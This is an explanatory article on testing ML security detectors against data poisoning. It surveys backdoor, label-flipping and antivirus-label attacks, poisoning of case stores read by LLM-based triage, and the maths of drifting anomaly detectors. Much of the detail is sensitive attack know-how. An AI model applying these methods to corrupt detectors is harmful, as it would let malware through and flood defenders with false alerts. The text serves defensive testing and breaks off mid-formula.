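# Testing whether AI-driven security detection tolerates poisoned data: failure injection, time to recovery and the limits of the tests

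## What does it mean for a security detector to tolerate poisoned data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. It matters in computer security because many programs that detect malicious software, network intrusions and spam now learn from examples, and keep learning after they are deployed. The examples come from outside sources, such as uploaded files, network traffic and messages that users report as junk, and some are supplied by the attackers the programs are meant to catch.

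Engineers routinely test whether a computer system keeps working when a disk fails or a network link drops. The same question applies to a detector whose training data an attacker has corrupted, but it takes more care to answer because the detector usually keeps issuing verdicts, some of which are wrong.

### From a file to a verdict and back

Suppose a program file arrives on an office laptop as an email attachment. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, describe how modern endpoint protection, the security software that runs on individual machines, handles such a file. A scanner first compares the file with signatures, which are stored patterns of known malware. If one matches, the software quarantines the file and warns the user. Otherwise, a small model on the laptop scores the file, and the laptop uploads it to the vendor's cloud if the score exceeds a threshold. Software there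 extracts a fuller set of features, which are measurable properties such as the system functions the program calls, the fields in its header and its network traffic. Analysts then use automated tools to decide whether the file is a new threat. If it is, the vendor writes a new signature, updates the model and sends both to every protected machine, so the verdict on one laptop's attachment affects detection on all the others.

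In the notation of *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), a file's features form a list of numbers x. EMBER, a research collection of Windows files, has 2,381 features per file. The model turns x into a score f(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the file is malicious, and the software raises an alert when f(x) is greater than a threshold τ. A lower τ catches more malware but raises more false alarms. A person or another program later attaches a label y, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, and the pair (x, y) joins the training set for the next version of the model. The detection pipeline is the whole chain, from collected data to labels and retraining.

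A network event goes through the same process, though the terms differ. An analyst in a security operations centre receives the alert and escalates or dismisses it, and that decision can serve as the label. *REFINE* (2026) describes a triage system that learns from these decisions. Microsoft's *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) released a dataset of one million incidents, with triage labels from customers' analysts, for building and evaluating such systems. Labels and corrections that return to training after deployment are called feedback data. *REFINE* explicitly assumes that nobody manipulates this data. It also treats conflicting labels as differences of judgement between analysts, which is sensible in an honest organisation but would make a planted dismissal hard to distinguish from a sincere one.

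### Why the model keeps learning

Training a detector once on trusted data and never retraining it would protect it from poisoned data, but the detector would miss more malware as malware and ordinary software changed, which researchers call drift. Minnei and colleagues measured this effect with no attacker tampering with the training data. On EMBER files from 2017 and 2018, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, a model that was never retrained caught 56.6% of malware on average over the following months. The same type of model, retrained every month on fully labelled data, caught 86.7%. On Android apps the gap was smaller, 71.9% against 83.1%.

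Retraining needs labels, and labels are scarce. Vhito and colleagues cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute of more than 30 million new malware strains and unwanted programs in the first half of 2026, or roughly 165,000 a day, which is more than any team of analysts can read. When Minnei and colleagues had only a tenth of each month's EMBER files labelled, choosing those on which the model was least certain, the detector still caught 85.5% of the malware. Using the model's own confident predictions as labels took less analyst work, but the detector then caught only between 47% and 52%, which was worse than with no retraining at all. Wrong labels can therefore damage a pipeline without any attack, and a tester has to separate that damage from the damage caused by poisoning.

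Tolerance also depends on how new data reaches the model. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) contrasts two designs. In periodic retraining, the pipeline stores incoming data in a buffer and trains a new model from it after a fixed interval, or when performance drops below a set level. In incremental updating, often called continuous updating, each new item adjusts the existing model as it arrives. A buffer lets the defender inspect a batch before the model trains on it, and each retraining leaves a numbered version to restore. Continuous updating follows drift faster but gives the defender no chance to inspect new data first unless engineers add that step.

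In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of periodic retraining that builds a new model only when the incoming data has measurably shifted. It was nearly as accurate as retraining at every interval and retrained far less often. Presumably an outsider who can shift the incoming data also has some influence over when the model retrains.

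Designers also have to choose how long to keep old data. If the training set only grows, a poisoned sample stays in it until someone removes it. If the pipeline keeps only a sliding window of recent data, the sample eventually drops out, but the model may have caused months of harm by then.

### What an attacker can want, and with what means

The usual vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) separates poisoning from evasion by the stage at which the attacker acts. Evasion happens after training: the attacker disguises a file so that a finished model misjudges it, and the model itself stays as it was. Poisoning happens during training and changes the model, so the harm can fall on files the attacker has never touched, and it lasts until someone repairs the model. (An attacker who can alter the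 model's parameters directly commits what NIST calls model poisoning, which is a different problem from bad data.)

When a detector keeps retraining on new files, evasion can turn into poisoning. A malicious file that gets past the checks with a "harmless" label becomes a bad training example for the detector's next version. The attack in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) relies on this step.

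Attackers poison data for different reasons. The crudest aim is to make the detector worse at everything until its owners stop relying on it. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it because performance drops so much. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misjudge only a few chosen samples, such as one new piece of ransomware. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err only on inputs containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later add it to the files meant to evade detection.

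Some attackers instead want harmless software flagged. The taxonomy has no separate class for this. In an early example, which is listed under availability poisoning, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. An attack that got one competitor's program flagged would better fit the definition of targeted poisoning. Treating false alarms as a separate aim is useful in testing because they are measured separately from missed malware.

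How an attacker poisons the data depends mostly on who sets the labels. In label flipping, the attacker gives samples the wrong label. This takes little knowledge of the model, though NIST notes that degrading its overall performance this way may require control of a large share of the training data. An attacker who controls labels and wants only one file misjudged can succeed with several mislabelled samples. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct and the attacker crafts the features instead. NIST considers this realistic for malware, since anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, while antivirus products outside the attacker's control supply the labels. Because the attacker cannot change the labels, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. The attack by Dolejš and colleagues falls between the two types, because the attacker fools whatever sets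 the label instead of setting it directly.

### Counting the damage

Recall is the share of malicious events that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector catches 95 malicious events, misses 5, and raises about 1,000 false alerts from the 999,900 harmless events. About one alert in 12 is real.

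Now let poison double the false positive rate to 0.2% and leave recall alone. The analysts face about 2,000 false alerts, and only one alert in 22 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes, the work grows from about 183 hours to 349. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, falls from 99.90% to 99.80%. A dashboard that shows only accuracy would record a dip of a tenth of a percentage point. (A detector that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.)

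The extra alerts waste time and can also weaken the response to real threats. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) notes that analysts have limited capacity, so needless escalations delay serious investigations. It therefore compares triage methods on 74,909 alerts from live operations under a constraint on harmless escalations. Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that users stop heeding warnings after enough false ones. A poisoner who raises the false positive rate may thus get malware through without lowering recall.

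Recall and the false positive rate are averages, so a backdoor that affects only a few inputs can leave them almost unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as intended. Suppose four of the 95 malicious events the detector used to catch come from one attacker, who has planted a backdoor and puts the trigger into all four. If the poisoned model passes all four, the attack success rate is 100%. Recall falls only from 95% to 91%, which a month of unfamiliar malware might cause anyway, and the false positive rate does not change. Testers also need to measure the attack success rate on the clean model, since a detector that already misses 5% of malware will let some of the attacker's files through without any poisoning.

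### What "tolerant" has to specify

Tolerance is a term from dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on computer systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines its vocabulary. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures despite faults.

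In a detection pipeline, the poisoned sample is the fault, the distorted rule the model learns from it is the error, and the missed ransomware or flood of false alerts is the failure. Each does not always lead to the next. Thousands of honest samples may outweigh the poisoned one. A model with a backdoor may run for months before anyone presents the trigger. Until someone finds it, the backdoor is what Avižienis and colleagues call a latent error.

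The scheme needs one adjustment, because a healthy detector with 95% recall misses five malicious events in every hundred, so a single miss is not evidence that tolerance has broken down. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition allows for occasional misses, but somebody has to decide what frequency and severity are acceptable.

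A pipeline can stay acceptable in several ways. It can block the poison with a filter that rejects suspicious samples before training. It can absorb the poison if the training method, or a vote among several models, gives the bad samples too little weight to change verdicts. It can degrade, but only within a limit fixed in advance. Or it can detect the harm after it occurs and recover, for instance by reverting to an earlier model and retraining on cleaned data.

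Absorbing poisoned data, which engineers call masking, carries a risk. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the redundancy it depends on. A vote among ten models gives the same verdicts when poison has corrupted two of them as when it has corrupted none, so the pipeline needs some way to detect the two. When recovery needs outside help, Avižienis and colleagues class the repair as maintenance, but they add that it counts as tolerance within a larger system that includes the people who do the repairing. For a detection pipeline, it makes sense to test that larger system, since analysts and engineers are part of its daily operation.

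A usable definition is that a pipeline tolerates poisoning if its performance stays within a stated limit, or returns to it within a stated time, when a stated attacker controls a stated amount of the data.

A claim of tolerance is indefinite if it omits any of the four. Suppose a pipeline has 95% recall before poisoning. Flipping the labels of 1% of its training data lowers recall to 92%, flipping 5% lowers it to 70%, and the team needs three days to notice and restore the detector. An operator who requires 90% recall and expects attackers to reach 1% of the data can call this pipeline tolerant. An operator who expects them to reach 5% can do so only if three days below the limit are acceptable. A few hundred clean-label samples might also plant a backdoor that lets all of the attacker's files through while recall stays at 94%. The pipeline would then meet a limit on recall but fail one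 on attack success rate.

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker controls, but it is ambiguous unless the report also states which set of samples the share is taken from. In a training set of 24 equally large months of data, 1% of one month's intake is about 0.04% of the whole.

The stated amount of poisoned data is hard to replace with a probability, because attackers choose when and how hard to strike. Engineers can estimate failure probabilities for disks because disks wear out at predictable rates. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues reported that probabilistic evaluation of security against intentional faults was widely thought unfeasible or uninformative. They pointed to aerospace specifications, which instead list the types and numbers of faults a system must survive. A poisoning budget similarly specifies how much poisoned data a detector must tolerate,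 and it has the same weakness, since a real attacker may not stay within it.

The limits also should not simply be as strict as possible. Avižienis and colleagues cite the specification for a new American air traffic control system as an example of how unjustifiably high requirements drive up costs. It at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year; a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes.

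## How does poisoned data get in, and what harm has been shown?

A poisoning budget is realistic only if an attacker could get that much bad data into the pipeline, so a tester needs to know which sources outsiders can write to. These usually include files that strangers upload, labels from antivirus products, and reports from users and analysts. Some newer systems also keep a store of past cases for a language model to consult.

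In all the experiments below, researchers added the poisoned data to a training set themselves and measured the harm. Only two also checked whether a real labelling service would produce the wrong labels the experiments relied on. None traced a poisoned file into a company's own training data.

### Files that anyone can upload

Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good detector, and harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. Many companies therefore buy data from threat-intelligence platforms. The best known is VirusTotal, which scans each upload with more than 70 antivirus engines.

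In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed how an attacker could use such a feed to plant a clean-label backdoor. The attacker adds the trigger, a set of chosen feature values, to harmless files and uploads them, and the engines correctly label the files harmless. To choose the trigger, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for a file into a contribution from each feature. Summing these contributions over many files shows which features most affect the model's verdicts.

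The researchers tested the attack on an early version of EMBER with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features per file. One target was a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, and a trigger of eight features, the model detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger. The researchers counted only malware that the clean model had caught, so the detection rate before poisoning was 100%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was more resistant and needed a larger trigger. At the same poisoning rate, it detected about 5% of the malware with a 32-feature trigger and under 1% with a 128-feature trigger.

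This attacker knew the model and its training data and could set any feature. Real files have to keep working after they are changed, and the researchers found only 17 features that their tool could alter independently on arbitrary Windows programs. When they confined the attacker to those 17 and made the attacker plan the trigger on a different type of model, the poisoned detectors still caught about 55% of the triggered malware. When they also limited the attacker to a fifth of the training data and a stealthier trigger, detection by the tree model fell by only about 11% at a 1% poisoning rate and by about 40% at 4%. The same 1% poisoning rate therefore hid either nearly all of the triggered malware or about 11% of it, depending on what the attacker knew and could change. A test report that gives the poisoning rate but not the attacker's knowledge omits most of what determines the result.

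Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, needed a tenth as much poison. They reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone else's malware, so they designed a trigger to work only in combination with traits already shared by one author's malware family. They used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set, about 100 apps, let 74% to 98% of malware carrying the trigger evade detection, depending on which of ten families they protected. The trigger was less selective than they intended, because it also hid 9% to 66% of other authors' malware when they added it to those apps.

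The damage hardly showed in the usual scores. F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alerts that are real), stayed between 0.923 and 0.928 on clean apps, compared with 0.926 for the unpoisoned model. These results come from editing lists of feature values, but the attack also worked when the group built triggers out of real app code. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training set to plan from, the success rate stayed at 95% for one family but dropped from 95% to 49% for another.

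In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) have since reported a repair method that works against both backdoors. Attackers can still introduce poisoned data wherever a pipeline trains on public uploads. The Jigsaw Puzzle experiments mixed old and new apps at random to exclude the effects of drift, so they don't show how long such a backdoor would survive in a detector that keeps retraining.

### Labels copied from antivirus engines

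Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot control what the antivirus engines decide, but two later studies showed that an attacker sometimes can.

Antivirus engines rely heavily on short byte patterns from known malware, whereas a learned detector usually works from a summary of the whole file. A very small edit can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. When that verdict is used as the training label, the edited file enters the training set mislabelled. If the set contains enough of these near-copies, the trained model misclassifies the original file too, although the attacker never altered it. Like the attack by Dolejš and colleagues, this one works by tricking whatever assigns the labels.

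Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, used this to make harmless Android apps look malicious. Their method, AndroVenom, adds a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malware to a part of the app that common feature extractors skip. The file does nothing when the app runs. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and all of them were flagged, each by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the extra file. No engine flagged these, so the added file had caused the alarms. They then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated everything that followed, to avoid polluting data that other people train on.

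In the simulation, the researchers tried to get the TikTok app flagged. With the alert threshold set to allow 1% false positives, five mislabelled variants, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough in at least 80% of runs for every model they tried. At a stricter threshold of 0.1%, a linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants in the training set, while gradient-boosted trees flagged it in half the runs with 50 variants and in all of them with 500. The same poisoned model can therefore pass or fail a test depending on where the operator sets the threshold. The simulation covered only this target, and the researchers generated the variants as feature values, not as working apps.

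AndroVenom depends on a known blind spot in the feature extractor and can only produce false alarms. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Jigsaw Puzzle) presented Bi-Iocane, which has neither limit. It works on Windows programs and can cause both false alarms and missed malware. The attacker needs to submit files and read the engines' verdicts, but needs no knowledge of the detector that will later train on them.

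Most of the evidence comes from a controlled experiment that the researchers ran on 13 antivirus engines. Targeting one engine at a time, they changed the verdict from malicious to harmless for an average of 91% of malware, ranging from 83% for Microsoft Defender to 99% for Vba32. They also found byte patterns for ten of the engines that made harmless files look malicious in an average of 86% of attempts.

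Next they chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and made as many as 100 mislabelled near-copies of each. They combined the 13 engines into one source of labels, which marked a file harmless only if all 13 engines did. They added the copies to the training data of eight detectors, which together used six ways of representing a file, including byte sequences, program graphs and images. With 100 copies per target, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the original targets, labelling 96.66% of the malware harmless and 87.50% of the harmless programs malicious. With only five copies per target, the average was 56.25%.

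The 100 copies for each target make up 0.06% of the training set, and the copies for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. Separate runs with one target each suggest that 0.06% can be enough. At that level, all eight detectors missed the WannaCry ransomware in one set of runs and flagged a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product in another. Two hand-picked files are weak evidence, so a tester should run both the single-target and the many-target case.

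As with the backdoors, the attack was hard to detect from ordinary scores. The largest drop in F1 on clean files, averaged over the eight detectors, was 0.15 percentage points (from 97.43% to 97.28%), when Microsoft Defender was the only label source. The researchers also tried six existing defences, most of which look for training samples that stand out from the rest. Under the 13-engine labels, the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against the strongest defence.

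The researchers' check on VirusTotal supports only half of this. They uploaded 30 altered harmless programs, and the average number of engines raising an alarm rose from zero to 25.9. People who build training sets commonly treat a file as malicious once about ten engines flag it, so these files would have been mislabelled. For 30 altered malware samples, the average fell from 52.4 engines to 29.4, still far too many for a harmless label. Yang and colleagues estimate that evading all of VirusTotal's engines would take only small further changes, but acknowledge that this is a rough calculation, not a proof. An attacker can therefore get harmless software mislabelled on the real service, but getting malware labelled harmless has worked only against the 13 engines in the laboratory.

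### User reports and analyst verdicts

Spam filters learn from the mail they receive, so anyone who can send a message can supply training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that spam full of words from legitimate mail could teach SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, to block legitimate mail.

SpamBayes gives each word w a spam score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail:

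P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h(w) is the same share for the legitimate messages. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.17, which counts in a message's favour. Now 101 attack messages arrive, all containing "invoice" along with thousands of other everyday words, and the filter learns them as spam. The score rises to 0.69, and a genuine invoice starts to look suspicious. (SpamBayes also smooths the scores of rare words, which this example ignores.)

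The labels in this attack are correct, since the messages really are spam. The attacker needs to know little more than the language the victim writes in. When the attacker controlled about 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter marked so much legitimate mail as spam or "unsure" that the researchers judged most users would gain nothing from keeping it. At 2%, however, the attack messages together contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so a limit on message length might have exposed them.

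A more focused version of the attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker had to guess some of the words in that message. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the verdict on 60% of the target messages. That percentage is approximate because the test covered only 20 targets.

Mail providers also train their filters on users' reports of messages as spam or not spam, and attackers submit false reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on work at Google, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report whether any of them let more spam through.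 He recommends, among other countermeasures, limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. Such a limit would restrict a thousand false reports from five accounts much more than a thousand from a thousand accounts, so a tester should vary both the number of reports and the number of accounts.

Analyst verdicts are harder for an outsider to manipulate. Setting them directly requires a dishonest employee or a stolen analyst account. An attacker might be able to influence them indirectly, much as in the SpamBayes attack, by generating a long run of harmless events that resemble a planned intrusion. Analysts would correctly dismiss the alerts, and a triage model that learned from those dismissals could then rank the real intrusion low. *REFINE* assumes that nobody manipulates this feedback, so its results don't show how well this attack would work. A tester can measure that by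 injecting such dismissals.

### Which models suffer most from wrong labels

The type of model affects how much harm wrong labels do. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four types on three public collections of network traffic from household and industrial connected devices. When they flipped labels in the training data and retrained each model, accuracy fell by up to 40%. Logistic regression (a simple linear model) and neural networks lost the most. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, lost less, but the drop was still noticeable. Label flipping did more damage than the other kinds of poisoning they tried, such as adding extreme or artificial data points.

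The paper does not state what share of the labels were flipped, so it is of limited use for setting a poisoning budget. Its results support a ranking of the models, but not a claim that any of them tolerates a given amount of poison. Accuracy can also hide weak performance here. On one dataset, the random forest trained on clean data scored 99.3% on accuracy but only 74.2% on F1.

In the AndroVenom simulation of Android malware detection, Lan and colleagues relabelled growing shares of the training set from harmless to malicious and measured how much malware three models still caught, with false positives held at 1%.

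| Model | No poison | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Linear model | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |

The order matches the result for connected devices, which makes it more credible that tree ensembles withstand indiscriminate label errors well. That advantage does not extend to targeted attacks. At the strict threshold, gradient-boosted trees learned to flag TikTok while the linear model did not, and Severi and colleagues found the tree model easier to backdoor than the neural network. Lan and colleagues suggest that a more flexible model can learn the attacker's exception alongside the general rule. If so, a team that chose its model because it resists random label flips might be more exposed to an attacker who wants one particular file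 passed as safe or flagged as malicious.

### Cases and documents that a language model consults

Some triage systems search a store for the entries most similar to an alert, and a language model reads those entries with the alert before giving a verdict. The store may hold closed cases, notes the system saved from earlier work, or documents such as threat reports. A planted case that records a similar alert as harmless could sway the verdict.

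Unlike the attacks above, this one leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The planted entry can take effect the next time the system retrieves it for an alert, without retraining. Deleting it should end the effect, unless the system has written new cases that repeat the error. The poisoning rate is also a poor measure of exposure. Suppose the model reads the five most similar cases from a store of 100,000. One planted case is 0.001% of the store, but if the search step selects it, it is a fifth of the cases the model reads.

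Outsiders rarely have direct access to such a store, but they write much of what goes into it. Alerts contain email text, file names and log fields that the attacker chose. If the system saves a summary of every closed alert, an intrusion it wrongly dismissed becomes a precedent for dismissing the next one. An attacker would need to know or guess which wording makes the search step select the planted entry.

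The experiments described so far all retrain a classifier, so their success rates do not apply to a case store. Until a team measures this route in its own system, it has no basis for assuming that the risk is smaller or larger.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

The most often catalogued case, which concerns VirusTotal, appears in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits its discovery to researchers at the security company McAfee. They noticed a group of ransomware samples that shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had identical compile times. Someone had used a program-rewriting tool to generate many variants of one original file. According to a copy of the original case text hosted by Hack Liberty, several vendors began to label the variants as that ransomware family even though most of them would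 not run.

The researchers observed the wrong, or at least meaningless, labels. The case text also lists the poisoning of vendors' models as an outcome, but cites no source for this. It is unclear whether whoever made the variants meant to poison anything, since criminals also generate variants just to evade detection.

In an older, disputed case, two former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of tricking competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and claimed that some of these products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. Kaspersky denied this to Reuters and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform.

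Other accounts make it likely that someone was deliberately causing false alarms. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* noted that AVG and Microsoft had earlier described such a campaign without naming a culprit. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both Dr.Web and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared malware intelligence. The claim about Kaspersky comes from a rival, and the account describes experiments rather than sabotage. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from such attacks was hard to assess because antivirus products raise false alarms for many other reasons.

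The best-supported reports of real poisoning attempts come from Gmail, where Google observed them directly but reported no resulting harm. Measurements of damage to a learned detector come from laboratory experiments.

### Routes to include in a test

The table lists what a tester can inject for each route. The samples do not have to be real malware or working attacks if the test adds feature values and labels directly to a copy of the training data.

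| Route | Who can write to it | What the attacker must know | What to inject | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared file feeds | Anyone who can upload a file | Which features the detector uses; similar data and a similar model help | Harmless samples with a chosen pattern and correct labels | Laboratory: 1% poison hid from about 11% to over 97% of triggered malware (Severi and colleagues); 0.1% hid 74–98% of one family's (Yang and colleagues, Jigsaw Puzzle) |
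| Antivirus labels, to cause false alarms | Anyone who can upload a file | Which byte patterns the engines flag | Near-copies of one harmless program, labelled malicious | VirusTotal engines gave the wrong labels; harm to detectors in the laboratory only (Lan and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, Bi-Iocane) |
| Antivirus labels, to hide malware | Anyone who can upload a file and see the verdicts | Which bytes each engine's verdict depends on | Near-copies of one malicious program, labelled harmless | Laboratory only, with 13 engines; on VirusTotal too many engines still raised alarms (Bi-Iocane) |
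| Incoming mail | Anyone who can send a message | The victim's language; for one target message, some of its words | Correctly labelled spam containing everyday words | Laboratory: 1% made a filter useless (Nelson and colleagues) |
| User reports | Account holders, including fake accounts | That reports influence training | False "not spam" reports, from few accounts and from many | At least four large attempts on Gmail, with no harm reported (Bursztein) |
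| Analyst verdicts and traffic labels | Analysts, intruders using their accounts, and perhaps outsiders who generate decoy events | Which alerts analysts dismiss | Flipped labels; correct dismissals of events that resemble an attack | Laboratory, traffic labels only: accuracy fell by up to 40%, at an unstated share of flipped labels (Wulnye and colleagues) |
| Stored cases and documents | Analysts, the system itself, and outsiders whose text appears in alerts | What makes the search step select an entry | A false precedent for a harmless verdict | Not measured in any study in this table |

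## What happens when poisoning is spread over many updates?

Most of the experiments described above trained a model only once on the poisoned data. A pipeline that keeps learning can behave differently, because each update changes the conditions for the next. For example, a filter that compares new data with the current model may accept a sample in March that it would have rejected in January, because the model has changed since then. The pipeline may also store old samples and train on them again, or use one model to choose which samples analysts inspect for another. A test that injects a single batch and measures only the next model misses these effects.

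### A detector that follows its data

A detector simple enough to work out by hand shows the effect. Suppose it watches one number, such as the scaled size of requests to a web server, and keeps a running average θ of what is normal. When a new value z arrives more than a distance r from θ, the detector raises an alert and discards the value. Otherwise it accepts the value and updates the average:

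θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηz

The learning rate η is a small number such as 0.01. Normal values average 0, so θ stays near 0 unless someone interferes. An attacker who sends a fraction ε of the values wants to raise θ until the detector accepts a value it would currently flag.

The simplest attack always sends r, the furthest value the detector accepts at the start. If we assume for now that the detector never rejects a normal value, the incoming values average εr + (1 − ε) × 0, so θ settles at εr.

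A better-informed attacker keeps track of θ and always sends θ + r. The average change in θ per update is now

η[ε(θ + r) − θ] = η[εr − (1 − ε)θ]

This is positive until θ reaches εr/(1 − ε), where it becomes zero. The limit is higher because the hostile values move ahead of the average, and only the normal values pull the average back.

With r = 3 and a hostile share of 5%, the limit is 0.15 for fixed poison and 0.158 for moving poison, so the two tests are almost equally severe. At a hostile share of 40%, the limits are 1.2 and 2.0, so a test with fixed poison badly understates the danger.

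A small difference can still decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker controls 15% of the data and wants the detector to accept the value 3.5, which requires θ to reach 0.5. Fixed poison fails because θ stops at 0.45, but moving poison can succeed by pushing θ to 0.53.

The learning rate appears in neither limit. Lowering it delays the attack but does not reduce the eventual shift, so the length of the test matters. With η = 0.01, the attacker in this example needs about 340 updates on average, of which about 50 use hostile values. A tester who stopped after 100 updates would find θ at about 0.30 and might wrongly conclude that the detector had held. (When the poisoning stops, the same rule pulls θ back towards 0, which matters for measuring recovery.)

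### When the detector starts rejecting normal data

Real detectors do reject some normal values, and they reject more as θ moves away. Rejected normal values don't pull the average back. Suppose the normal values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, again with r = 3. The table shows where θ settles on average when the learning rate is small.

| Hostile share | Fixed poison, no normal values rejected | Moving poison, no normal values rejected | Fixed poison, with rejection | Moving poison, with rejection |
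|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.29 | No limit |

The assumption is harmless when 5% of the values are hostile, but at 40% it hides a complete failure. Each accepted normal value pulls θ back by the distance between them, so the pull at first grows as θ rises. But the detector also discards more normal values as θ rises, and the average pull peaks at about 1.45 per normal value, when θ is near 2.1. Each hostile value pulls the other way by 3. Once the hostile share exceeds roughly a third, the hostile pull is stronger at every θ, and θ keeps rising on average for as long as the attack lasts.

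The false positive rate gives some warning. It rises from 0.27% at the start to 1.4% when θ reaches 0.8, but only to 0.31% when θ is 0.16. An operator would probably notice the shift caused by a 20% share but miss the one caused by 5%.

### How much of the traffic an attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this type of detector with many features instead of one. The detector tracks the centroid, which is the average position of recent data, and flags anything further than r from it. One update rule they studied is the moving average above, with η equal to 1 divided by the training window size. They proved that the attacker's best move is to place each point exactly r from the current centroid, in the direction of the attack to be hidden. The centroid then shifts by at most ε/(1 − ε) radii on average, the same limit as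 in the one-feature case.

The formula also gives the share of the data an attacker needs, which is at least D/(1 + D) for an attack that lies D radii outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov calculated this share for 20 types of web exploit, using real requests to a web server as the normal data. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the formula gave 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. An outsider would struggle to supply that much of the traffic to a busy public site, but reaching that share would be easier on a quiet internal server.

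The number of points the attacker needs also depends heavily on how much old data the detector keeps. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker supplies everything that arrives afterwards. To move the centroid by three radii, the attacker needs 3,000 points if the detector keeps a fixed-size window. If it keeps every point it has ever accepted, the attacker needs at least 19,000, because each new point counts for less than the one before. Unlimited memory therefore gives strong protection against this attack, but for the same reason the detector stops following legitimate changes in the traffic. Kloft and Laskov considered that unacceptable for a detector meant to adapt.

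They also dropped the assumption that the detector accepts all normal points, and added a safeguard in its place. If the false positive rate passes a set level α, the operator restores a safe earlier state and switches learning off. The limit on the shift becomes

(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α))

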